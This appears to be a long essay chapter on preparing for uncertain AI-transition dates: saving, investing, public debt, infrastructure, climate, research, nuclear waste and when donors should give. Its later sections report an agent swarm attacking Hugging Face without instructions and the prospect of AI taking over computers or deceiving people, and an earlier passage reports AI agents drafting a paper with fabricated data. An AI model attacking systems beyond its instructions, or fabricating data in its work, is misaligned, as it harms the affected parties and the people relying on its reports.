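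One scenario shows why a worker might save more. Productivity grows one percentage point a year faster than official projections assume, unemployment rises by two points, and the share of adults in the labour force falls by four. All the extra income goes to owners of capital in the richest fifth of the population. A worker could lose her job long before she planned to retire, and years without work would also reduce her Social Security pension, which depends on past earnings. Unless the government redistributed the gains, she would benefit from the growth only if she owned capital.

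The choice of forecast therefore affects where she should keep her savings more than how much she should save. If she expects a transition by 2030, she may need the money in her thirties, so she should keep more of it outside accounts that penalise early withdrawal. If she expects one in 2050, she has until her mid-fifties to build up capital.

People who have already retired face a different risk, which is that their pensions will fall behind wages. American Social Security bases a new pension on wages but then raises it only in line with prices. If wages grow 2% a year faster than prices, a pension loses a third of its value relative to wages over 20 years. If they grow 5% faster, it loses more than 60%. The pensioner can still buy the same food but may not be able to afford a human carer. The British state pension rises at least as fast as average earnings, so it avoids this problem at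 a higher cost to taxpayers.

### What to hold

Some savers might buy shares in AI companies as insurance against losing their income to AI. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models a household that can buy shares in listed AI companies but not in private ones. In the model, there is a small chance each year of a singularity, which raises total consumption by 50% but halves the household's share, so the household consumes 25% less.

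Listed AI companies' share of all dividends rises from 15% to 32% after a singularity, because their dividends grow 3.2-fold while other companies' dividends grow by 20%. AI shares therefore pay the most when the household most needs money, so it is willing to pay more for them.

| Yearly chance of a singularity | Price of AI shares per dollar of dividends | Price of other shares per dollar of dividends |
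|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $10.40 | $9.80 |
| 0.5% | $15.50 | $11.10 |
| 1% | $26.50 | $13.30 |
| 1%, with a 20% chance that it kills everyone | $20.50 | $12.00 |

This insurance costs the household about three times its fair price. When the chance of a singularity is 1%, $100 of AI shares pays about $3.80 a year in dividends and $100 of other shares pays about $7.50, so the household gives up roughly $3.75 a year by choosing AI shares. If a singularity comes, the model's equations imply that the AI shares will be worth about $235 and the others about $120. A 1% chance of that extra $115 is worth $1.15 a year on average, which would be the fair price. The household accepts the higher price because, at the level of risk aversion Chen assumes, an extra dollar is worth about three times as much to it once its consumption has fallen by a quarter.

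If share prices reflect a yearly chance of only 1% and a saver thinks it is above 3%, she should expect to profit from AI shares even if she is indifferent to risk. But she can't tell what chance real prices reflect, because they also depend on expected profits. The paper's evidence is only suggestive. The technology-heavy NASDAQ index has risen about 50% more than the S&P 500 since 2015, but part of that reflects higher earnings, and the S&P 500 also contains many AI companies.

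The model is not usable for people who take early forecasts seriously. With its standard parameters, the price of AI shares becomes infinite once the yearly chance of a singularity exceeds about 2.8%, partly because the model allows repeated singularities. Scott Alexander's dates for AI that can do most knowledge work imply a yearly chance of at least 6% until 2045.

AI agents wrote almost all of the paper from Chen's page-and-a-half outline. In a preface he wrote himself, Chen says one of the paper's propositions is incorrect as stated. According to that proposition, a household that can't insure itself may rationally block AI development that would make people richer overall, but this holds only if there is no risk of extinction. The share prices above don't depend on the proposition.

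In a more extreme version of the model, total consumption rises tenfold but the household's consumption halves. A 30% tax on AI owners' consumption, with the proceeds going to the household, would leave it with 3.5 times what it had before, even if the government wasted 27% of the money. In that case, tax policy would matter far more to most savers than their choice of shares.

Savers also can't buy everything that might gain value. A fund that tracks the stock market doesn't include privately held firms. Dynan and colleagues cite an estimate that these firms' share of American corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19%.

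Long-term bonds are risky when interest rates might change sharply. If the yield on a bond that pays out in 26 years jumps from 2% to 10% after inflation, its price falls by 86%. But it is unclear in theory whether AI would raise or lower rates, so the bond might gain value instead. A pension fund that owes fixed amounts can avoid this risk by buying bonds that pay out when its pensions fall due, because a change in rates then affects its assets and debts equally. An individual without fixed obligations has more reason to spread her money across shares and bonds of different lengths.

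### What governments assume about AI

The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO, 2026) expects productivity to grow faster, partly because of wider use of generative AI. According to Dynan and colleagues, CBO assumes AI will add 0.1 percentage points a year to that growth over the next decade, or about 1% in total. CBO has published no figure for later years. AEI, a Washington think tank, reports that CBO expects the economy to grow by 1.8% a year through 2036, compared with 3.0% in the Trump administration's projections.

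In its 50-year projections for Britain, the Office for Budget Responsibility assumes that output per hour will grow by an average of 1.4% a year (*Fiscal risks and sustainability*, 2026). It expects AI's effect on this growth to increase, and cites estimates of that effect from under 0.2 to 0.8 percentage points a year.

| Scenario | Government debt as a share of GDP |
|---|---|
| United States, CBO's projection | 175% in 2056 |
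| United States, productivity growth 0.5 points a year faster | 136% in 2056 |
| Britain, OBR's main scenario | about 300% in 2075–76 |
| Britain, productivity growth 0.4 points a year faster | about 180% in 2075–76 |
| Britain, faster growth but public spending keeps its share of GDP | only slightly below the main scenario |

Even the fastest scenario from Dynan and colleagues adds only one percentage point to productivity growth. None of these scenarios comes close to explosive growth, so they can't be used to estimate public debt after a transition. Leaving out explosive growth is reasonable for a main projection, and the OBR stresses that its scenarios are meant to illustrate pressures on current policy, not to forecast. But a government that used only these figures would have no estimate of public debt under two of the three forecasts.

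The scenarios show that growth alone may not fix public debt. In the second row of the table, 30 of the 39 points of improvement come from spending growing more slowly than the economy. Voters might not accept pensioners falling far behind workers, or schools and defence getting an ever smaller share of a richer economy. The last row gives a scenario for Britain in which spending keeps up with the economy.

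The gain also depends on who receives the extra income. The government taxes capital income less than labour income. In the scenario with one extra percentage point of growth, giving all the new income to owners of capital therefore reduces American debt no more than half a point of growth shared between capital and labour would. If the richest fifth of households received all the extra income, from both capital and labour, debt after 30 years would be lower by 94% of GDP.

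AI's effect on medicine could push budgets either way. If ageing and higher incomes were the only things raising British health costs, debt in 2075–76 would be about 190% of GDP, almost as low as with faster productivity growth. But in *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?*, Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash (2026) list longer lives among the forces that would offset the benefit of AI-driven growth. They estimate that a very large productivity boost could reduce American deficits by about 5% of GDP by 2036, but that effects specific to AI could reverse more than half of this reduction.

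Elmendorf, a former head of CBO, told Columbia Gorge News that he would assume a bigger boost from AI than the agency does, though he doubted that anybody could know. Governments have to make decisions despite this uncertainty. For example, the Social Security retirement fund will run out of reserves in 2032, according to AEI, so Congress will probably have to negotiate a solution before anyone can be sure whether the forecasts of a transition by 2030 were right.

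Waiting for AI to solve the problem of public debt is risky. The OBR estimates that Britain would need to raise taxes or cut spending permanently by 3.8% of GDP from 2031–32 for debt to be near today's level at the end of the 50-year projection, and that delay would make the eventual change larger. If an AI transition made the change unnecessary within a few years, the government could reverse it.

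Dynan and colleagues suggest starting small policies that could grow quickly, or passing laws with automatic triggers. For example, the government could begin buying company shares for the public if capital's share of income rose above a set level. With a trigger, politicians who disagree about the date of a transition can still agree on what to do if one starts.

### Assets that last 10, 30 and 100 years

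A bus fleet might last 10 years, a solar farm 30 and a sewer 100. Suppose each provides the same benefit every year from the start of 2027, and planners discount future benefits at 2% a year. The last column is for a project whose total benefit would normally be 1.5 times its cost.

| Life of the asset | Share of its value that comes before 2030 | Share that comes before 2050 | Share of later benefits that must survive a 2030 transition for it to be worth building |
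|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 32% | 100% | 51% |
| 30 years | 13% | 82% | 62% |
| 100 years | 7% | 43% | 64% |

If a transition comes in 2050, the bus fleet will already have worn out and the solar farm will have paid for itself, but the sewer will have been worth building only if at least 42% of its benefits after that date survive. If a transition comes in 2030, what an asset does matters much more than how long it lasts. The solar farm and the sewer would then need nearly the same share of their remaining benefits to survive, even though the sewer lasts 70 years longer.

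People will need sewers and flood barriers for as long as they live in cities. A commuter railway depends on people travelling to offices, so it could lose most of its passengers if AI did their work. A power line could become more valuable, because AI and robots would need electricity. A planner who can't tell whether people will keep commuting might buy the land for a railway now and postpone laying the track.

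If robots made construction cheap, a government that had just finished an expensive flood barrier would regret not waiting, but a city without a barrier can flood in the meantime. Building a low wall now, on foundations strong enough to support a higher one, gives some protection and allows the city to finish the job more cheaply later.

Projects that last a century face large uncertainties even without AI. The OBR's 2026 projection of Britain's population in 2074 is about 10 million lower than the one it published two years earlier, mainly because it assumes lower migration and fewer births. For someone deciding how large a sewer to build, that revision may matter as much as a change in the probability of an AI transition.

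### Climate

Even if AI makes clean energy cheap in the 2030s, that energy can only prevent emissions from then on. Part of the carbon dioxide that people emit today will stay in the air for thousands of years unless someone removes it, which weakens the argument that spending heavily on clean energy now is wasteful.

Waiting to cut emissions would also require a cheap way to remove carbon dioxide from the air. The world emits about 40 billion tonnes a year, so ten more years at that rate would add 400 billion tonnes. Removing all of it at $100 a tonne would cost $40 trillion. A much richer world might be able to afford this, but removal would not bring back extinct species or quickly rebuild melted ice sheets.

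Suppose that preventing a tonne of emissions now costs $100, and that by 2040 removing a tonne will cost either $20, if AI produces a breakthrough, or $300 otherwise. At a 2% discount rate, waiting is cheaper only if the chance of a breakthrough is above about 60%. Including the damage done before 2040 would raise that threshold. The prices are invented, but the method shows how confident someone would need to be in a breakthrough for waiting to make sense. Few forecasts of AI cover the cost of removing carbon.

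A transition by 2030 could also make early investment more valuable. Explosive growth could multiply energy use about 14-fold in a decade, and an economy that met even a small part of that demand with coal and gas would emit far more than today's. Factories that can already mass-produce solar panels and batteries would then be worth much more than their owners had expected. If the transition comes in 2050, most of today's wind and solar farms will have worn out by then.

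Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) expects the country's commitment to reach net zero emissions by 2050 to add about 0.5% of GDP to public investment at first, and nothing after 2050. In 2025 it estimated that climate damage could reduce British GDP by 8% by the early 2070s if the world warmed by just under 3°C, as Newswav (2025) reported. Britain can't prevent that warming by itself, so the two figures aren't the cost and benefit of one policy. But a country that waits for better technology risks losing much more than it saves.

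The stronger argument for postponing some spending is about which climate projects to fund now and which to delay. A city that needs more electricity this year gains nothing by waiting for a better solar panel in 2032. But a company planning a large plant to make clean cement by an expensive, unproven method might reasonably build a small one first, because AI could find a better method before the large plant opened.

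### Medical and scientific research

Researchers can separate work that AI may soon redo in hours from work that has to happen at a particular time. *Hedging the Singularity* is an example of the first kind. Chen reports that AI agents can now turn an outline into a largely correct first draft in a few hours, whereas this was highly impractical when he tried it in April 2025. An economist planning to spend three years on a similar theoretical model might reasonably do something else first.

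The same experiment shows the value of real data. An AI system can fit many models to a historical record, but it can't create the record if nobody kept one. According to Chen's log, the opening figure of the AI-written paper still used fabricated data in the fourth round of corrections. The final version uses historical share prices that people recorded at the time.

Medicine has many records of this kind. The Framingham Heart Study, for example, has tracked the health of residents of a Massachusetts town since 1948 to see who develops heart disease. If a similar study starts in 2027 and a transition comes in 2030, it will have three years of data and stored blood samples from the start. Better AI might find causes of disease in those samples that today's researchers would miss, but the 2027 samples can't be collected later.

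The three forecasts therefore affect how scientists should design such a study more than whether they should start it. Scientists who expect AI to do the analysis should spend less on software and more on collecting data. They should store larger samples, record details that nobody can yet interpret, and ask participants to consent to uses of their data that no one has thought of yet. They will still have a good study if no transition comes, and if one comes in 2050, they will already have 23 years of observations.

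Clinical trials are harder to classify. AI can't shorten a ten-year trial of a stroke drug, but it might find a much better drug before the trial ends. Sponsors can reduce this risk by building a shared network of hospitals and patients that can test several drugs and replace the weak ones. The network will still be useful even if every drug in its first trial becomes obsolete.

Builders of a large scientific instrument should start some parts earlier than others. A telescope's software may be out of date before the telescope opens, so they should write it late in the project. They should start the mirror and the building early because these take years of physical work, and if the telescope is not ready in time, scientists will lose observations of brief events such as exploding stars.

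### Nuclear waste

Spent fuel from nuclear power stations already exists, so someone must keep it away from people whatever the forecast. The fuel contains plutonium-239, which has a half-life of about 24,000 years. Surface stores need guards, repairs and money for as long as they hold waste. Engineers design deep underground repositories to stay safe without any of these once sealed.

Ordinary cost-benefit analysis gives little reason to build a nuclear waste repository, because at a discount rate of 2% a year, a death a thousand years from now counts about one 400-millionth as much as a death today. The better reason is that the people who used the electricity created the danger, and those who will live near the waste never agreed to it.

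If a transition comes by 2030, robots might dig repositories for radioactive waste more cheaply, or AI might help scientists convert the most dangerous waste into materials that decay sooner. A government could therefore choose a repository that lets its successors retrieve the waste for the first few decades. It would not be justified in leaving waste in a leaking tank while it waits for better technology, because the leak may spread in the meantime.

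A transition could also go badly and leave nobody willing or able to maintain the surface stores of nuclear waste. A sealed repository would still protect the survivors. Disposal is unusual among long projects because its benefit doesn't depend on later generations being rich, well governed or able to understand today's machines.

### If the singularity doesn't happen

In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) argued that planning more than 50 years ahead could be very important if a singularity never came. He still thought a singularity was the most likely non-catastrophic outcome, and that it would make long-term thinking impractical. His argument is a good reason to plan even for a future that seems unlikely.

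He gave the talk to the Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking. In its opening scenario, the "Age of Failed Dreams", nobody learns to write software that makes full use of powerful hardware. Large automation projects fail so badly that their owners abandon them. Demand for better chips then falls, manufacturers stop improving them, and research that relied on faster computers stagnates. By 2040, the singularity has still not happened, and elderly computer enthusiasts in care homes are still waiting for it.

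By late 2026 this particular route to failure looked unlikely, because AI was already writing nearly all the code for many software teams. A singularity could still fail to happen because experiments stay slow or ideas become too hard to find. Vinge's three scenarios for the centuries afterwards don't depend on the reason for the failure:

- In "A Return to MADness", countries again threaten one another with enough nuclear weapons to destroy civilisation, and environmental problems make war more likely.
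- In "The Golden Age", population falls peacefully, everyone reaches a high standard of living, and civilisation then grows slowly for thousands of years.
- In "The Wheel of Time", disasters repeatedly knock civilisation down and people rebuild it.

He found the third much more plausible than the second. He admitted that people know almost nothing about how long such cycles would last, except that the worst disaster could kill everyone.

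Vinge did not assign probabilities to the scenarios. In an earlier talk to computer scientists, *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005* (Vinge 2005), he had said that considering several scenarios gives a planner more flexibility than "betting the farm on one vision of the future". The planner lists each scenario's early symptoms and watches for them. For example, a pension fund could track workers' share of income, and a research charity could track how often AI completes real research tasks without help.

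His first long-term priority was avoiding catastrophes that could end civilisation. He also recommended research into longer, healthier lives, arguing that people who expected to be alive in 500 years would care more about what happened then. That may be true, but the OBR's figures suggest that longer lives would strain public budgets unless people also worked longer.

He argued most strongly for building self-sufficient settlements away from Earth, partly as a refuge and partly because people have only one civilisation to learn from. He compared this with medicine, where no one can discover the effects of a lifelong diet from one person, but a study like Framingham can follow thousands. Many separate settlements could try different ways of living and tell one another by radio what had gone wrong.

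A space settlement would be a useful refuge from a disaster confined to Earth, though perhaps not from a hostile AI system that could also travel through space. Comparing settlements would be an extremely slow way to learn, since dozens of societies would first need centuries of separate history. Building settlements is a poor substitute for reducing the danger of nuclear war in this century.

Someone who expects the Wheel of Time should also leave things people can use after a collapse. In the Long Now Foundation's (2007) summary of the talk, the lasting heroes of that future are archaeologists and "software dumpster divers" who recover lost tools and techniques. A nuclear repository or seed bank whose only instructions are in a computer file could be useless to them. Engraved metal plates with drawings would be cheap by comparison and useful under all three of Vinge's scenarios.

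Vinge's most practical proposal was a way to pay for cheaper space launches. In 2007, putting a kilogram into orbit cost $5,000 to $10,000, and he wanted governments to reject any large human spaceflight programme that did not first aim to cut this at least tenfold. Governments could promise a certain amount of business every year to anyone who reached a set price. They would not have to guess which technology would succeed or when, and would pay nothing if none did. They could buy carbon removal or a vaccine in the same way, whichever AI forecast they believed.

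## Philanthropy and risk reduction: whether to act now or later

Donors who want to prevent a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic have more freedom over when to spend than a city that needs a flood barrier, because most of the people they hope to help have not been born. Longtermists, who give great weight to how present actions affect the distant future, therefore disagree about whether to spend now or invest the money for their successors. Singularity forecasts matter a great deal to this choice because a singularity could end the chance to use the money well.

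### The case for waiting

Philip Trammell, the economist who reviewed growth models with Korinek, is the best-known advocate of *patient philanthropy*, which means investing money now to give away more later. In an example from 80,000 Hours' *Phil Trammell on how becoming a 'patient philanthropist' might allow you to do far more good*, $1,000 invested at 5% a year becomes $17 million in 200 years. MacAskill (2020) calculates in *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?* that if a fund's returns exceed world growth by one percentage point, its share of the world economy will rise sevenfold over the same period.

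In *RPTP Is a Strong Reason to Consider Giving Later*, Trammell (2018) compares the interest rate with the rate at which doing good gets more expensive. If investments grow by 5% a year but the cost of saving a life rises by 7%, a fund can save fewer lives the longer it waits. But he thought the chance to learn mattered far more than either rate, because he knew of no good way to forecast the long-run effects of what people do now.

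The best time to give also depends on when others give. *Dynamic Public Good Provision under Time Preference Heterogeneity* (Trammell, 2021) models two funders who support the same cause but differ in patience. In the simplest case, the impatient funder pays for everything at first and the patient one pays for everything later. The patient funder thinks the cause already gets too much of its money early, so she has no reason to add to the early spending. If she controls only a tiny part of the total funding, a law that made her spend a minimum share of her fund every year would be almost as bad for her as losing all of it.

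In *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, Bouchard (2025) imagines giving $10 billion to poor people, who could invest it in a share index fund themselves and earn the same return as a foundation. If they would rather buy food or repair a roof, a foundation that invests the money for a century is overruling them. This is a good objection to delaying cash gifts, but a weak one to saving money to prevent a pandemic in 2090, because many of the people at risk have not been born yet and cannot receive anything now.

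### When the risk outweighs the return

A patient fund might never serve its purpose, because a government might seize it, later trustees might spend it on something else, or a transition might leave nothing useful for it to buy. If the fund grows by 5% a year and there is a fixed yearly chance that one of these happens, its expected value is multiplied each year by 1.05 × (1 − that chance).

| Yearly chance of losing the opportunity | Expected value of $1 after 10 years | After 30 years | After 100 years |
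|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $1.63 | $4.32 | $132 |
| 1% | $1.47 | $3.20 | $48 |
| 6% | $0.88 | $0.68 | $0.27 |
| 20% | $0.17 | less than $0.01 | almost nothing |

If money would be useless after a singularity, waiting is better than giving now only if the yearly chance of a singularity is below about 4.8%. Someone who held that view and accepted Scott Alexander's dates, which imply a yearly chance of at least 6% until 2045, should give now even if today's opportunities are unexceptional. But if money kept half its usefulness afterwards, a dollar invested for 30 years at a 6% yearly risk would be worth about $2.50, and waiting would be better.

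In *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines*, Dickens (2026) considers this choice for his own donor-advised fund, an account holding money set aside for charity but not yet given to one. He assumes that his money won't matter after the singularity, and wants to give the same amount every year until then. If he planned for ten years, he would give a tenth of the fund each year. Ignoring investment returns, a singularity after three years would leave 70% of the fund unspent, and one after 30 years would leave him with nothing to give for the last 20.

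### Whether this is the hinge of history

The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote that "we live during the hinge of history" and that the next few centuries would be humanity's most dangerous and decisive. If he was right, longtermists have a strong reason to spend now.

MacAskill tests a stricter version of the claim, that people alive today are among the very most influential who will ever live. He defines a time's influence as the good a donor can expect to do by spending a given amount directly, instead of investing it.

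His first argument is that this would be an extraordinary coincidence. If a hundred trillion people are still to come, the chance that a randomly chosen person is among the million most influential is one in 100 million. Raising that chance to one in ten would take evidence about ten million times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. In a typical medical trial that just reaches statistical significance, that ratio is about three.

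Evidence often overcomes very low starting odds. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards is extremely unlikely, yet people rightly believe the order they see dealt. MacAskill replies that the hinge claim is more like seeing a pack dealt in perfect order, which should make people suspect that it wasn't shuffled. People easily overrate the importance of their own time. More than 2,000 years ago, the Chinese statesman Li Si urged his ruler to unify the country because this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages".

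His second argument is that people's influence has grown as their knowledge has improved. A well-educated European in 1600 who wanted to help humanity believed that witches could summon storms, and knew nothing of most threats to humanity's survival. We would want such a person to pass their money on to us, so perhaps we should pass ours on to later generations.

MacAskill accepts that the present is unusual. Civilisation is still on one planet, so a single disaster could end it, and technology is advancing much faster than it can keep advancing for long. He considers the speed of progress the best argument for the hinge claim, because a period that produces more inventions is more likely to produce the decisive one. But he doesn't think it shows that this century matters more than the next few. In *The Hinge of History Hypothesis*, Mogensen (2022) criticises both of MacAskill's arguments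 and finds his definition of influence ambiguous.

A donor deciding when to give needs to compare the present only with times her fund could reach, not with all of history. If this century and the next nine are equally likely to be the most influential, this one starts with a 10% chance. Evidence ten times as likely if this century is the most influential as if it isn't would raise that to 53%. MacAskill still thinks it unlikely that we are the most influential people of the next thousand years, but this claim requires far weaker evidence than the one about all of history.

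When MacAskill wrote, he could fairly say that the case for a decisive AI transition rested on informal arguments rather than data. METR has since provided the sort of evidence that was missing, finding that AI had helped to double the pace of progress at Anthropic. This finding helps in judging whether a transition is near, but is little help in judging whether donors can improve the outcome. Even a decisive decade would not be influential in MacAskill's sense if nobody knew what to fund.

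His conclusion also doesn't affect the table of risks, because he treats the yearly chance of extinction, or of some group gaining permanent control, as part of the discount rate and not as part of how influential a time is. A donor can therefore agree with him about the hinge of history and still give everything away this year because she thinks the yearly risk exceeds the return on her investments.

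### Donors who expect an explosion soon

People who expect an early intelligence explosion can also disagree about when to give. According to Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* (2026), MacAskill suggested in a draft that a large donor might give away only about 5% of the current budget before the end of 2029. The rest would stay invested, perhaps in AI companies, until the explosion was under way and money could buy huge amounts of AI labour. Manifund thinks the share given away by then should be 30–50%.

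Its main reason is that many future donors already own shares in AI companies. In its example, a donor could provide half of all the money in the field by giving $1 billion this year. If she waited until her investments had grown tenfold, other donors' AI wealth would have grown tenfold too, and they would be giving $1 trillion a year. Her $10 billion would then be only 1% of the field's money.

Trammell's model of patient and impatient funders supports the same conclusion. In the model, waiting is better when other people's money arrives early, so giving early should be better when their money will arrive late. *We need unhobbled donors*, a post on the forum LessWrong, likewise urges small donors to act before the large AI fortunes do. The argument depends on the new donors giving, and to the same causes. Manifund distributes donations, so it has an interest in donors giving sooner.

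Besides money, new organisations need time to hire people, find out what works and earn trust, and a tenfold budget in 2029 might not speed this up much. Trammell's point about learning is also weaker because, if everyone waits to learn, nobody runs the projects they would learn from. A commenter on *Reasons to sell frontier lab equity to donate now* argues that donors will be wiser in a year mainly because of what people do during that year.

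MacAskill seems to accept part of this. Manifund quotes him as saying that spending now to create better ways of giving later will often look best of all. If so, the two sides disagree mostly about how much of today's charity creates those better ways.

These beliefs already affect ordinary charity. The forum post *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion* reports a grant to GiveWell, which recommends global health charities. According to the post, the grant was roughly as large as everything GiveWell expected to distribute in the year, and a belief in AI's potential to transform global health influenced the decision.

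### What can wait for better AI

A sceptic might object that people should prepare only by working on *alignment*, which means making AI do what people intend. If superintelligent AI is hostile, no other preparation will matter, and if it is aligned, it can solve the remaining problems better than we can. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this for some work. Paying people to search for new drugs, for example, helps only the patients who would benefit before AI takes over the search. They also see limited value in preparing now for advanced nanotechnology, which they expect late in an explosion, though they would like a few people to become experts in it.

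They would prepare early for any problem that arrives before the AI that could solve it. For example, a group might use moderately capable AI to seize control of a country. The group would then control the more powerful AI that came later, so nobody else could use it to restore the balance of power.

Some other problems can best be solved before they arise. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect countries to make major new agreements about outer space by around 2027, and the last significant one has lasted almost 60 years. Training officials and negotiating treaties also take years, and better AI might not make either much faster.

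Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed fifth of the world's future resources to a one-in-five chance of all of them, because a fifth of an enormous economy would buy most of what either wants. Once one country had won, it would have no reason to share. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making the winner keep its promise would be very hard.

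Early work can also allow AI to help sooner. Researchers can collect the data that a specialised system will need, and governments can change rules that stop officials from using the best models. Getting this help a few months earlier might matter a great deal if a year of the explosion contained a decade of progress.

The test requires guessing the order in which AI will acquire abilities, which is hard to forecast. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing in advance on a trigger for treating the explosion as under way, such as AI automating half the labour of machine learning researchers. To be useful, a trigger would need a much more exact definition. AI that helps with most research tasks but completes none alone, as at Anthropic in late 2026, might or might not count.

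### Buying time

Another option is to postpone the problem. Lifland and colleagues, who expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. They thought companies were not on track to align such a system and that China could probably steal its training method.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed something milder in September. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, had two reasons for wanting slower progress: AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without instructions to do so. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over computers across the internet. He suggested three steps:

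1. Companies give outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees.
2. AI companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

Amodei thinks a pause made little sense when people proposed it in 2023, because researchers could not have used the time well. The models available then were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently, so studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying bacteria to learn about human psychology. He believes today's models can teach researchers so much that one or two extra years would greatly reduce the danger. Such a delay would help only if people did the right work in the meantime, whereas delaying a long computation helps because the tools improve by themselves.

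In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed laws that would include a speed limit. A company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve later ones until perhaps 60 to 90 days after developing it. In Ord's terms, this would set a minimum generation time.

Lifland (2026) estimated the rule's effect with the AI Futures Project's model in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. If the rule began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement, it would delay a superhuman AI researcher by about two months and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. A 14-day wait, which Anthropic had agreed to try, would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four if it stayed in force throughout. Delaying one large training run by six weeks while other research continued would gain only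 two or three days. These estimates are all very uncertain, but they suggest that a strict-sounding rule can change a planner's dates very little.

Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he also wants to keep advanced chips from China so that the United States keeps its lead during a slowdown. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than that lead, so China would have to agree to slow down too. Their choice of policy depends heavily on how long it takes to learn to align superintelligent AI, which nobody has done yet.

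A forecast can look wrong because it led to a slowdown. Lifland and colleagues assumed no substantial deliberate slowdown when they estimated their dates. If governments impose one and no superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, the forecast will have been useful, but critics will be able to say it failed. Checking it fairly would require evidence of what the companies held back.

The slowdown would also change the best plan for everyone else. If it cut the yearly chance of a transition from 6% to 4%, the patient fund in the earlier table would gain about 0.8% a year on average instead of losing value. A donor who pays for a successful campaign to slow AI down therefore has more reason to save the rest of her money.

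Mowshowitz had seen no plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if someone built it in 2027, so he too wanted more time. He also insisted that plans work even if 2027 is not decisive, and this test helps in choosing how to gain that time. A campaign that used up all its money and political support to win a one-year pause would fail the test. A law that gave evaluators permanent access to AI companies could meet it, because that access would still be useful in 2035.

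### Resilience and ordinary institutions

Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to take decades to transform society, favour building resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from many kinds of harm. They oppose trying to keep powerful AI in a few hands because this would be hard to enforce and would create single points of failure.

Building resilience doesn't require knowing when a singularity will come. If more companies repaired known faults in their software, Amodei's swarm would find fewer computers to take over, and so would ordinary criminals. Monitoring sewage for new viruses would help against a natural pandemic as well as one designed with AI. Some of MacAskill and Moorhouse's proposals would also build resilience, such as paying technical experts in government more and dropping hiring rules that reject skilled people without formal qualifications. Resilience is weaker against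 fast-moving threats. A society that recovers well from separate accidents might still be unable to stop an AI system that outwitted its defenders everywhere at once.

Thorstad, who rejects the singularity hypothesis, also doubts that high estimates of risk justify longtermist priorities. Suppose the chance of human extinction is 20% a century and never changes. Humanity can then expect to survive about four more centuries, and halving this century's risk adds about 50 years to that expectation. If the risk instead disappears after this century and people survive for ten million years, the same halving adds a million years. Reducing risk therefore has enormous value only if the danger is temporary, and it is harder to show that the danger is temporary than that it is high.

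The size of the risk also depends on the forecast. MacAskill cites Toby Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance of an existential catastrophe this century, almost two thirds of it from misaligned AI. Someone who ruled out that danger would put the remaining risk at about 6%. That would still justify a lot of work on pandemics and nuclear weapons, but much less urgency about AI in 2027.

### The costs of being wrong

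If a foundation spends 40% of its money by the end of 2027 and nothing decisive has happened, it still has 60% of what it would have had by waiting. If it has spent only 5% and 2027 is decisive, the other 95% comes too late. This favours spending a substantial share early, even for a donor who thinks an early transition is unlikely, provided she can find something worth funding. Money spent badly in a hurry is lost whichever forecast is right, and it can damage a field that needs public trust.

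Slowing AI down could also do harm if the danger turned out to be smaller than people thought. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, many people would die for each year of unnecessary delay. But leaving AI unregulated because an intelligence explosion seems unlikely could do far more harm if one happened, and there might be no second chance to prepare.

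Credibility is harder to restore than funding. In 2023, an open letter asked AI laboratories to pause work on systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*, critics including the AI researchers Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell objected that the letter ignored the harm AI was already doing, and people who warned of extinction came to be called "doomers". Early in 2026, The Independent reported that the forecasters behind AI 2027 had moved their dates later. Ten months later, they were asking governments to act on the 2027 date after all.

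Politicians who remember the earlier revision might reasonably hesitate. Forecasters can reduce that hesitation by publishing their full range of dates instead of a single year, stating what they assume about policy, and naming a measurement that would change their minds. Then, if what they predicted for 2027 doesn't happen, a government can check whether AI slowed down, whether companies held it back, or whether the forecast was wrong from the start.
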